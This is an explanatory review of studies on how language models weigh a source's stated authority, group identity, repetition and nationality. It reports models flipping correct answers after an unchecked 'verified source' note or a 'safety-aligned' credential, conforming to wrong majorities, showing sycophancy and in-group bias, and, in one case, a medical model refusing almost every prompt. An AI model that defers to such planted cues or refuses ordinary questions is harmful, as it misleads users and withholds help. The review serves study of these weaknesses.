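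Hints can also change how a model handles the task. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 52.3% of the MedQA questions correctly without a hint. A first-year student's hint raised its accuracy by 6.2 points when the hint was right and by 18.1 points when it was wrong. The extra line may have helped the model with the format, regardless of its content. Comparing hints from sources of different rank is therefore more informative than comparing each with the baseline. When the wrong hint came from a physician instead of a student, Qwen's accuracy fell 6.3 points below the baseline.

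Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, also lost accuracy when given a wrong hint. Phi-4-Reasoning started at 69.5% on MedQA and fell 37.9 points after a physician's wrong hint, while Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model with a baseline of 62.3%, fell 22.5 points. But the team read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so none of the models wrote out any reasoning first. Under these conditions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got only 25.7% of the unhinted questions right, which is close to guessing. The experiment shows that training for reasoning does not by itself prevent deference, but it didn't test whether a model that reasoned at length would notice the physician's mistake.

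The gradient also depended on the subject. On the algebra questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 20.9 points when the wrong hint came from a high-school student and by 22.8 when it came from a professor. Its baseline accuracy was only 27.6%, so it could not have fallen much further.

Not every sign of expertise has a large effect. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that found little effect from stated expertise alone, but a stronger effect when the speaker wrote in the first person than in the third. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), an academic title in front of an invented person's name also had only a weak effect. Relevance may be one reason, since an unspecified doctorate is much weaker evidence about the budget of an invented event than a physician's rank is about a diagnosis.

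### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj compared experts with sources that have no special standing, using questions that the models could usually answer alone. Two sets of 300 yes-or-no questions tested reading comprehension (BoolQ) and multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA), and a third asked for moral judgements (ETHICS). The researchers told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was correct half the time, at random. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1.

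When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models matched it on 36.5% of BoolQ questions, compared with 16.0% when the wrong answer came from nine other language models. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on StrategyQA, and 63.9% and 38.7% on ETHICS. Bajaj and Tiganj call matching a wrong answer in this way harmful conformity. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models, with rates within two percentage points of each other on all three datasets.

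Some of these matches don't show conformity, because with only two possible answers, a model that makes a mistake unaided will automatically match a wrong group. The models answered about 10 to 12% of BoolQ questions wrongly unaided, so nine language models added only about 5 points to the error rate there, while nine experts added about 25. On ETHICS, unaided disagreement with the dataset's labels ranged from 13% to 38% across the four models, so 63.9% overstates the experts' influence by much more. This problem doesn't affect the 25-point gap between experts and other models, because the same questions and baselines apply to both.

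For Llama, the researchers also measured how far a group shifted the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other. On BoolQ, nine experts who were wrong shifted the log-odds toward their answer by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. These shifts multiply the odds of the group's answer by about 2,900, 40 and 10, respectively.

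Bayes' rule can convert these shifts into the accuracy they imply for each adviser. If nine advisers answer independently, each one adds log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the log-odds, where *r* is the probability that the adviser is right. Dividing each shift by nine and solving for *r* gives 71% for an expert, 60% for another language model and 56% for a friend. These are modest accuracies for a question about a short passage. By this measure, Llama did not give nine independent experts too much weight, and it may have given all three groups too little. The same shift would be far too large if the experts had copied one another, and nothing in the prompt indicated whether they had. The experiment therefore shows that the word "expert" has a large effect, but not whether that effect is excessive.

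In a second experiment, the models were given conflicting answers from one person and one language model. They rarely changed their original answers, doing so on about 7% of BoolQ questions when the person was an expert and 4% when the person was a friend. When they did change, they moved toward the expert in 91% of cases on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS, but toward the friend in only 40%, 38% and 28%. These results suggest that the source's expertise mattered, rather than its being human, despite the study's subtitle, "Human Experts Matter More Than Other LLMs". A human friend had less influence than a language model, and no condition included a language model described as an expert.

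### A claim of verification

Search tools and document databases often give a model claims that carry some assurance of quality but no person's name. Kumar and Chopra tested the effect of such an assurance by adding an endorsement of a wrong answer to trivia questions, beginning "According to the verified source". They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions a model got wrong with the endorsement among those it had answered correctly without it. The questions were not multiple choice.

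The note flipped between 44.7% and 87.5% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, but only 0.6% in Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. Kumar and Chopra then compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The table gives the flip rates for five of the models and the increase in wrong answers that each cue caused on a separate matched set of 1,024 questions.

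| Model | Flip rate, verified source (%) | Added errors, source (points) | Added errors, user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4 | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9 | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

A user's mistaken claim of expertise barely changed the answers of GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but an unnamed verified source changed many of them. Developers have worked to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users because they are users, and these results suggest that reducing it does not also reduce deference to third parties. The difference was smaller in other models. The user's claim had 85% as much effect as the source's in Qwen3.5-27B and 75% as much in OLMo-3.1-32B, while the two had similar effects in OLMo-2-32B.

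The two cues differed in wording as well as speaker. "Verified" implies that somebody has checked the answer, whereas "pretty sure" expresses some doubt. In a separate study, Kumar and Chopra gave five open models the same wrong answer under four kinds of attribution. In every model, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest flips and a verified source the most, though the two intermediate wordings did not always fall in order between them. All four conditions included a short note naming the wrong answer, so the presence of a note cannot explain the trend. Some of the gap between source and user may therefore come from the source's stronger wording.

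A model would be sensible to follow a source that somebody has actually verified, even if it was 90% sure of another answer. But anyone can write the word "verified" without checking anything. A model that treats the word as proof of a check gives an anonymous note more weight than it can justify, which is closer to authority bias in the strict sense than following a physician on a medical question.

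Gemini's resistance shows that large models need not behave this way, although Kumar and Chopra could not inspect the model to find out why. Their software could interpret only about 77% of Gemini's answers, compared with more than 90% for every other model. But only 2.8% of the interpretable answers were wrong with the misleading note, about the same as without it, so a large hidden effect is unlikely.

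### When two sources disagree

In all of these experiments, a model's answer depends both on how much weight it gives the source and on its confidence in what it learned in training. Schuster and colleagues removed the second factor by using invented facts. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the alternatives were equally plausible, so the model could only use the sources to choose between them. The researchers also invented the sources, so that a model's familiarity with a real newspaper could not affect the result.

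The researchers measured preference by the change in a model's answer once they added the sources:

preference for A's source = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model reads two tables that give different nationalities for Sarah Kim. Without sources, it gives table A's answer a probability of 0.60, perhaps because A comes first. When the researchers attribute A to a government registry and B to a social-media user, the probability rises to 0.72, a preference of 0.12 for the registry. They then repeat the test with the tables in the opposite order. If the probability of A's answer now rises from 0.40 to 0.48, the preference is 0.08. On average, the source labels raise the probability of the registry's answer by 10 percentage points. Measuring the change from the probability without sources, in both orders, avoids mistaking a tendency to choose the first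 table for trust in a source.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them favoured information with any source over information marked as having none. The overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social-media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as favouring governments over newspapers, newspapers over individuals, and individuals over governments. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the tables in most cases, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking.

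All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social-media users with more followers. In the 2023 opinion results, by contrast, follower counts had no significant effect. The difference may come from the task. Bian and colleagues showed one argument at a time, while these models had to choose between two incompatible facts with no other information. A small difference in credibility can decide such a choice even if it adds little to a single argument.

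A model's stated preferences did not always match its behaviour. The researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, models showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction when asked directly. In 38, a significant preference reversed. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

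The general ranking is reasonable, since a civil registry is more likely to have someone's nationality right than an anonymous user is. But at least one model, Gemma-3-4B, had a surprisingly small preference, favouring government over social media by 3.4 percentage points. For comparison, suppose that a registry is right 90% of the time and a user 70%, with independent errors. If two answers start out equally likely and the sources disagree, the probability of the registry's answer rises 29 points, from 50% to 79%. Those reliabilities are illustrative, but someone would have to consider the two sources almost equally reliable to justify a shift of 3.4 points.

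### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether the least credible sources could outweigh a more credible one by outnumbering it. In each version, social-media sources contradicted a table from a government source. In the first, two different users supplied identical tables. In the second, both tables came from the same user, so the second table added no evidence. The third named two users at the top of a single table, which kept both sources without repeating the text.

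All 13 models switched from favouring the government to favouring social media when the table appeared twice. The average preference moved by 33.9 percentage points from its value without the extra table when the two copies came from different users, and by 30.0 points when they came from the same user. When two users shared a single copy, it moved by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. The shift therefore came almost entirely from repeating the text rather than from the number of users.

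Under Bayes' rule, with the reliabilities used above, one user repeating a statement should leave the probability that the registry is right at 79%, because repetition doesn't make the statement more likely to be true. Two independent users should lower it to 62%, whether they gave separate tables or endorsed the same one. But the models changed their answers most when text was repeated and least when a second user endorsed the same table. This error is clearer than any shift toward an expert, because it does not depend on how reliable anyone thinks the sources are.

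Naming a government source still somewhat reduced the preference for repeated information, which was even stronger when neither side named a source. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition also weakened the preference but usually did not restore the original ranking. People show a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have encountered it before. Schuster and colleagues cite human research in which repetition overrode the credibility of the source.

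Repetition may also explain the 2023 gradient. A research paper on the toxicity of water can restate its claim in the introduction, the argument and the conclusion, while a tweet may state it once. The papers may have had more influence partly because they repeated the claim more often. This remains a conjecture, since Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables and did not test restatements within a document. Controlling for length alone would not rule out repetition as an explanation.

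### False advice in hospital notes

Real documents combine a source's standing with its style and content. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) studied these together in medicine in The Lancet Digital Health. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, although the hospital's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted false advice in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in hospital discharge notes and 8.9% when it came from Reddit. The basic prompt used for these figures asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information.

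Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and posts does not establish that, because they contained different claims. The notes were real hospital records in which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. The posts were 140 examples of health misinformation that physicians had picked from more than 760, and they included claims about garlic and mammography. Some of those rumours have been debunked many times, so a model may know the rebuttal from training. Mundane bad advice in an otherwise genuine record is less familiar and easier to miss.

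A third set of texts, 300 short clinical scenarios written and validated by physicians, also suggests that medical style alone does not make models accept false claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that the models accepted few of the false claims in these scenarios. Something other than medical language must have contributed to the high figure for the discharge notes, perhaps their length or the accurate material around the false sentence.

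Better evidence on authority comes from a part of the study that kept the claims fixed. The researchers presented each claim again with ten kinds of faulty argument, including an assurance that a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed it. This appeal to authority increased acceptance of claims in the discharge notes and clinical scenarios, but made no material difference to acceptance of the social-media claims. A clinician's endorsement may sway a model less when the model already recognises the claim as a myth.

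Most of the other arguments made the models less likely to accept claims or had no significant effect. The only one that raised acceptance overall was a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious medical consequences. Across all the texts, the models accepted nearly a third of the false claims under the basic prompt, but only about an eighth when the prompt said that many people supported them. The prompts also asked whether the text contained a logical fallacy, and an obviously weak argument may have made the models check the claim more carefully.

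Susceptibility varied widely between models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Several models trained specifically for medicine did worse than general ones. MediPhi, another medical model, appeared to accept nothing, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. This suggests that broader knowledge or better safety training can reduce deference, though Kumar and Chopra's results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 show that a capable model can still be highly susceptible to a different cue.

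There is also direct evidence against the idea that scientific style persuades models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that gave conflicting answers to controversial questions and examined which features made a model side with one page. Relevance to the question mattered most, and the models largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Schuster and colleagues point out that this work concerns a text's content and style rather than its source, so it doesn't contradict the effects of explicit labels. The findings do make the 2023 explanation less likely. A paper on the toxicity of water is highly relevant to whether water is poisonous, and it may have changed more answers than a tweet because it said more about the subject, regardless of its authority.

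## Social identity and social role: who is speaking

A label such as "expert" gives information about a source's competence. Other labels identify only the source's relationship to the reader or its group membership, which are often weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Bian and colleagues tested several of these labels in their opinion experiment and concluded that ChatGPT and Vicuna favour opinions from their own group. The labels they used support a narrower conclusion, and later experiments have separated group membership from hostility, reputation and nationality.

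### Friends, enemies and reputations

Bian and colleagues attributed the same opinion texts to "your best friend", "a stranger" or "your enemy", which they treated as in-group, neutral and out-group sources. ChatGPT and Vicuna moved less toward a text's position when it was attributed to an enemy than to a friend. The difference was statistically significant for both models and both sides of the debates.

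Friends had little or no advantage over strangers. Only one of the four comparisons between them was significant, for Vicuna on one side of the debates (p = 0.037). Even if the two labels had the same effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 nearly one time in five. A preference for one's own group should appear as a gap between friend and stranger, so the result is mainly that the models gave less weight to enemies.

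Reputation produced the same pattern. The researchers attributed the texts to an ordinary person, a celebrity, the government, an institution or enterprise, and the media, each described neutrally, favourably or unfavourably. The celebrity, for example, could be "respected" or "notorious". Both models moved less toward texts from sources with bad reputations than toward texts from those with good ones, but good reputations had no detectable advantage over neutral descriptions in either model.

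The study's test statistics imply that these differences were small, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations between friend and enemy and about 0.1 between good and bad reputations. Reading a text shifted ChatGPT's answers by much more than this, so a text from an enemy still had most of its usual effect. Reading a text shifted Vicuna's answers less, so the enemy label removed a larger share of the effect.

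The labels "enemy" and "stranger" cannot isolate the effect of group membership. "Enemy" also signals hostility, so a careful reader could discount an enemy's argument without favouring any group. A stranger may or may not share a group with the reader.

When the text was a research paper, the gap between friend and enemy in ChatGPT almost disappeared (p = 0.90 on one side and 0.38 on the other). Bian and colleagues concluded that high authority can override social identity. The evidence is thin, because they described the gaps for the other three styles as only slight, with p-values up to 0.08 except for one of 0.28. Showing an override would require testing whether the gap was smaller for papers than for other styles, which separate tests of each style cannot do. Vicuna's gap was also not significant for papers, though they saw no clear trend there.

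Labeling a source as an enemy or as having a bad reputation did not significantly reduce its influence on Alpaca. However, Alpaca's answers had barely changed in response to any text, so there was little influence to reduce.

### Groups with no meaning

Soffer and colleagues removed the hostility by using minimal groups, like those in Tajfel's experiments, alongside two real distinctions. They tested 12 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Nine sets of multiple-choice questions covered science, logical deduction and a text version of Asch's line test, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs.

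Each model first answered the questions alone. For each question it answered correctly, the researchers started a new conversation, showed it scripted answers from seven other participants, and asked the question again. All seven participants gave the same wrong letter without reasons. The model's conformity rate was the share of these questions on which it switched to the group's wrong answer.

One sentence in the system prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label beside each answer showed that participant's group. In the minimal version, the model belonged to Group Blue and the others to Blue or Green. A second version described the model as an AI assistant and the others as AI assistants or humans. A third named the model's family, such as Llama, and described the others as models of that family or GPT models. The last two descriptions were true, so they did not require the model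 to play a role.

Without any labels, the models conformed on 13.3% of questions. Asking them to reason step by step before answering lowered this to 6.7%. The table gives the conformity rates, in per cent, when the wrong answers came from the model's own group or from the other group.

| Groups | Own group | Other group | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
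| Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 5.6 |

When models answered without reasoning, an in-group majority raised conformity by 3.5 points on average, and an out-group majority lowered it by 5.6. As in the 2023 study, the out-group effect was larger than the in-group effect. The gap between the two was widest for Blue and Green, at 12.2 points. Swapping the colours gave nearly the same results, which rules out a simple preference for blue.

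Because the colours are meaningless, all of that gap is bias. The result for model families is even harder to defend, because a small open model followed GPT models less than half as often as models from its own family, although there is good reason to expect GPT models to answer at least as well.

Human majorities were an exception. The models followed them on 11.8% of questions, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to respect human input may keep the models from discounting human answers in the usual way. They also suggest, more simply, that the models may already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human, in which case similar rates would be expected with and without the label.

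Comparing the two labelled groups directly avoids this problem. The models followed AI majorities 5.6 percentage points more often than human ones, the smallest of the three gaps. Soffer and colleagues say the boundary between AI and humans produces the strongest in-group favouritism, because its in-group rate of 17.4% is the highest of the three. But the three rates are within a point of one another, so they provide little basis for a ranking.

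The pattern helps to distinguish conformity from sycophancy. If models conformed because training had rewarded them for pleasing people, they should follow human majorities most closely. A general habit of agreeing also would not explain why they follow Group Green less than participants with no label. Soffer and colleagues argue that the models instead learned the pattern from human writing, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

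Every majority in the experiment was wrong, so ignoring the out-group always helped the model. The experiment did not test cases where the out-group was right and ignoring it could hurt. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. Each tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest, so a stronger model might conform less on these questions but still conform on harder ones.

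### Where a discount for outsiders might come from

Evidence from text completion supports the idea that models pick up attitudes toward outsiders during their initial training. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten Chinese models to complete sentences beginning with the Chinese words for "we" or "they". They collected 297,600 completions, some of which concerned 240 named social groups, and used three automatic classifiers to label each completion as positive, negative or neutral.

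Nearly all the models wrote more positive sentences about "us" and more negative ones about "them". In models with only the initial training, the negativity toward "them" was clearly stronger than the positivity toward "us". Instruction-tuned models were more balanced. This fits the idea that the bias comes from ordinary text and that later training weakens it, at least in what a model writes about outsiders.

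Many of the effects were modest, with odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. If 20% of the sentences about "us" were negative, an odds ratio of 1.2 would mean that 23% of those about "them" were negative. The experiment also measured the tone of sentences, not whether models accepted claims. The models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were all instruction-tuned and still discounted out-group answers, so a model that uses a gentler tone toward outsiders may still give less weight to what they say.

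### Sharing points with agents and humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's point-allocation task for language models. They randomly divided 64 simulated students into two groups. Each student was played by a language model with a memory of earlier rounds. In each round, a student chose one of 13 ways to share points between two others. In one version of the task, the middle option gave 12 points to each, while the first gave 18 to one student and 6 to the other.

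When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice was close to the middle option, whether or not the allocator belonged to it too. When one recipient came from each group, the average moved to about the fourth option, which gave 15 points to the allocator's own group and 9 to the other. In-group bias also appeared in two further versions that changed how much the other group lost for each point gained. The bias was strongest when that loss was smallest, and it grew over successive rounds.

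The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Choices between the groups returned to the middle and no longer differed significantly from choices within a group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of treating people fairly that applies only while an agent believes the other party is human. In support, they found that the bias returned when they altered the agents' stored descriptions or memories to cast doubt on whether the other group was human.

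The study's title therefore describes what happened after this interference, not how the agents ordinarily treat people. Neither this study nor the one by Soffer and colleagues found that simply calling a group human led models to treat it worse than in that study's baseline. However, the agents no longer favoured their own side in sharing points when told the other group was human, whereas Soffer's models still followed AI majorities somewhat more than human ones. A fairness norm for dividing rewards need not affect whose answer a model accepts.

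Tajfel's experiment also appears in many textbooks, so models have probably seen its design and result during training. In this task, a model that is reproducing a familiar result could look the same as one with a general in-group bias. The conformity experiment is less exposed to this problem because it applied the labels to ordinary exam questions instead of using Tajfel's procedure.

### When one participant gives the right answer

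A single correct partner greatly reduced conformity among Asch's students. Soffer and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models by having one of the seven participants give the correct answer. Without group labels, average conformity hardly changed, going from 13.3% to 14.1%.

This average combined different results for larger and smaller models. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less when they had an ally, though by no more than 3.5 points. Five of the smaller ones conformed more, including one version of Qwen whose rate rose by 9.6 points. Adding more allies eventually reduced conformity in models of every size. In the two smallest models, conformity was 27.8% with no allies and 25.2% with two, but fell to 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four, when the correct answer had become the majority. The small models appear to have followed whichever answer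 had more votes.

Surprisingly, the model did not conform less to a wrong majority of AI assistants when one participant labelled as human gave the correct answer. In one example, a student proposed that a plant's mass increases in proportion to its exposure to light, and the model was asked what kind of statement this was. Six participants labelled as AI assistants called it a theory, while one labelled as human correctly called it a hypothesis. Across such questions, conformity to the AI majority was 20.0%, compared with 17.4% when all seven participants were labelled as AI assistants and answered wrongly.

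Averaged over the three kinds of group, an out-group ally raised conformity to an in-group majority from 16.7% to 21.4%, and an in-group ally lowered conformity to an out-group majority from 7.6% to 5.2%. Both changes strengthened the model's existing bias. Allies from the same group as the majority made no significant difference.

No reasonable estimate of reliability explains the first of these effects. Replacing one vote for a wrong answer with one for the right answer should make the wrong answer less likely, unless the dissenter is so unreliable that the model should believe the opposite of what they say. One possible explanation is that a dissenter from another group makes the division between groups more noticeable, because only the system prompt mentions a second group when all seven participants carry the same label. Soffer and colleagues suggest this mechanism for one of their later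 results, but they did not test it separately.

### Reasoning and safety credentials

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the group effects. The average gap between in-group and out-group majorities fell from 9.1 points to 2.5, and neither differed significantly from the unlabelled majority. The labels Blue and Green still had a small effect in both directions. The perverse effect of an out-group ally also largely disappeared, but an in-group ally still helped models resist an out-group majority.

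Working through a question gives a model evidence that does not depend on the other participants, which may explain the improvement. But it doesn't necessarily teach the model when to trust them. Soffer and colleagues cite other research in which reasoning made models less likely to accept a majority's answer even when it was correct. A written explanation can also leave out the cue that influenced the answer, so group labels may have affected the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention them.

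Telling models which participants were trustworthy helped much less. The researchers replaced the group labels with safety credentials, describing each participant as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned", or as audited or unaudited. When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, the model followed a wrong majority on 19.6% of questions if the majority had the credential and on 6.2% if it did not. When the model had the credential too, conformity to a credentialed majority reached 23.5%.

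The credential had a stronger effect than group membership, but membership still mattered. Models conformed more to an uncredentialed majority when they also lacked the credential, although no more than they did without labels. Adding a correct ally without the credential again increased conformity. Credentialed models' conformity to a credentialed majority rose from 23.5% to 35.8%, the highest rate in the experiment.

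A safety credential might be relevant to whether an agent will follow rules, but it is weak evidence that the agent can compare two lines or identify a hypothesis. The credential was also only an unchecked claim in the prompt, like the "verified source" in Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiment.

### Similar and dissimilar personas

Developers often give language models personas, short descriptions of people to act as, and place several of these agents in one simulation. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents favour others with similar personas. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, with personas from a large collection of invented Americans. For each persona, a language model wrote six others, ranging from "almost same" to "completely unrelated".

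An agent first answered a question alone, then saw answers from one similar and one dissimilar peer. In a sample prompt, the agent was a 35-year-old software engineer deciding on the capital of France. A data scientist of 34 recommended London, and a 28-year-old artist recommended Paris. In the basic test both peers were wrong, but in different ways, so correctness could not explain a preference for either. The researchers measured the preference with what they called the Tribe Coefficient:

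Tribe Coefficient = share of answers adopting the similar peer's error − share adopting the dissimilar peer's error

Suppose an agent can answer 100 questions correctly on its own. After hearing from both peers, it adopts the similar peer's wrong answer on 30 questions and the dissimilar peer's on 10. Its Tribe Coefficient is 20 percentage points. A coefficient of zero means both peers misled it equally often, which could be never or half the time.

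The coefficient generally rose with the difference between the two peers' similarity to the agent. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's coefficient was 4.3 points when the peers were almost equally similar to the agent and 20.8 when one was nearly identical and the other unrelated. Qwen3-8B's rose from zero to 35.5. Similar peers who were wrong also remained more influential than dissimilar peers who outnumbered them three to one.

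Lei and colleagues also tested what happened when one peer was right, the condition missing from Soffer's experiment. When the peers differed most in their similarity to the agent, GPT-4o answered 52.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly if both peers were wrong, 58.0% if only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87.0% if only the similar peer was right. When the peers were almost equally similar, the last two figures were 71.9% and 72.9%. The agent therefore missed many correct answers because it discounted the dissimilar peer.

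The effect was smaller when the agent heard from only one peer. On the same questions, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's error 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's error 30.8% of the time. Across all models and datasets in this test, the difference ranged from about 2 to 12 percentage points. Most of the influence came from hearing any answer. Identity mattered more when the agent had to choose between two answers, and the same seemed true of follower counts in the earlier experiments.

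Hiding the peers' personas reduced the coefficient to near zero. Lei and colleagues take this to confirm that identity caused the preference. The result does rule out some other difference in how the prompts presented the peers as the cause. But once the personas were hidden, the model had no way to tell which peer was similar, so a fair test could hardly have given any other result.

The agents' personas may also signal expertise. A data scientist who values analysis sounds more reliable on a technical question than an artist who prefers intuition, regardless of who is judging. This effect should partly cancel out across a broad mix of personas, because the peers most similar to an artist would be other artists. Comparing results by occupation would show how much of it remains.

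Another possible explanation is that the model was acting. The prompt told it to be a particular person, and a realistic portrayal might include trusting similar people. Soffer and colleagues avoided this by giving models true descriptions, or a meaningless colour, instead of a fictional life. Their smaller effects may better indicate how a model behaves without a role, while the effects Lei and colleagues found may be more relevant to simulations that use personas.

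Lei and colleagues also found more in-group bias in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects. They suggest that agents rely on identity when a question is hard. Some of this correlation results from how the bias is measured, because an agent that rarely changes its answer cannot have a large Tribe Coefficient. An uncertain agent should also give more weight to advice, but it has no reason to give that extra weight only to sources like itself.

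### Nationality and expected opinions

Nationality is a more complicated label than Blue or Green because people from different countries often hold different opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models to generate 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no source. In the others it attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

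When no source was given, the four models usually gave one another's statements average agreement ratings above 90%. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek, which a Chinese company developed, by 6.18 percentage points across all topics. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek's average rating fell by 24.43 points, compared with 14.22 for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by 4.51 points, which was not statistically significant.

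DeepSeek was developed in China but was not the most generous model to Chinese speakers, which suggests that models do not simply favour speakers from their home country. Judging by its explanations, DeepSeek appears to have assessed whether the opinion suited the speaker rather than whether the argument was good. When "a person" argued that Taiwan should be recognised as an independent state, it gave the statement 85%. When "a person from China" made the same argument, it gave 0%, on the grounds that such a person should support the principle that Taiwan is part of China.

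Similarly, DeepSeek scored a defence of press freedom at 95% when it came from "a person" and 20% when it came from a person from China, citing the country's state-controlled media. The bias was not only against Chinese speakers. Grok 2 scored a proposal for universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from a person from the United States, because it did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale saw no visible penalty for Chinese speakers on environmental topics, which conflicted less with an expected national view.

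Expectations could also raise agreement when a statement fits the supposed speaker. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement with statements from Chinese speakers was 1.17 points higher than without a source, while its agreement with those from American speakers was 1.47 points lower. But ratings were already so high that there was little room for an increase. A stronger test would attribute statements both for and against a government's position to people from the same country.

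Germani and Spitale suggest that models learn from their training text to expect people to share their government's views. Later training that rewards caution on sensitive subjects could also contribute. DeepSeek scored two statements supporting Taiwanese independence at 50% without a source, but at 0% when the prompt falsely attributed them to DeepSeek. In its reasoning, it weighed the quality of the argument against the official Chinese position. Either explanation could account for this case, but special training on Chinese politics would not explain Grok's answer about American healthcare.

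Averages also don't show how the changes were spread across statements. A fall of 24 points could mean that most ratings dropped slightly, or that about a quarter of the statements went from near-complete agreement to none. The examples resemble the second pattern, but Germani and Spitale chose them to illustrate the effect, so the examples can't show how common that pattern was.

Labelling a source as a language model had much less influence. Compared with giving no source, it lowered agreement by less than one point in three of the models and slightly raised it in o3-mini. The models showed no sign of the preference for AI majorities that Soffer and colleagues found. But the two experiments used different tasks, and Germani and Spitale did not tell the models they belonged to a group of AI systems.

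### Reports that models set aside

A model can also disadvantage a speaker by declining to judge them at all, even if it doesn't agree with them less or judge them unreliable. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a game in which the correct use of a report is known. Someone draws a chip from one of two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue, and reports its colour. The model must then estimate which urn the chip came from.

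The reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the model did not know this and had to estimate the reporter's reliability. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 70% in the blue urn are blue, and each urn is equally likely. A report of "red" from someone who is right 80% of the time raises the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. If the model sets the reporter's reliability at 50%, the probability stays at 50%. Arnold and colleagues counted an estimate of exactly 50% as declining to assess the reporter.

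The experiment used 6,600 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and several of Anthropic's Claude models, at different levels of reasoning effort. Only the description of the reporter changed. In one configuration, the model declined to assess a reporter with no description in 13% of sessions, one described as a white elementary-school boy in 17%, and one described as a Black elementary-school boy in 77%. Each of these figures comes from only 30 sessions, but the larger comparisons showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, declined to assess 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white.

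When Luna did assess a reporter, it trusted Black reporters slightly more, giving them an average reliability of 0.85 compared with 0.81 for white ones. The combined result still put them at a disadvantage:

average reliability = share assessed × reliability when assessed + share declined × 0.5

For Black reporters this gives 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5, or 0.69. For white reporters it gives 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5, or 0.78, close to the true figure of 0.80. An audit that excluded sessions where the model declined would have shown a small advantage for Black reporters and missed the larger loss.

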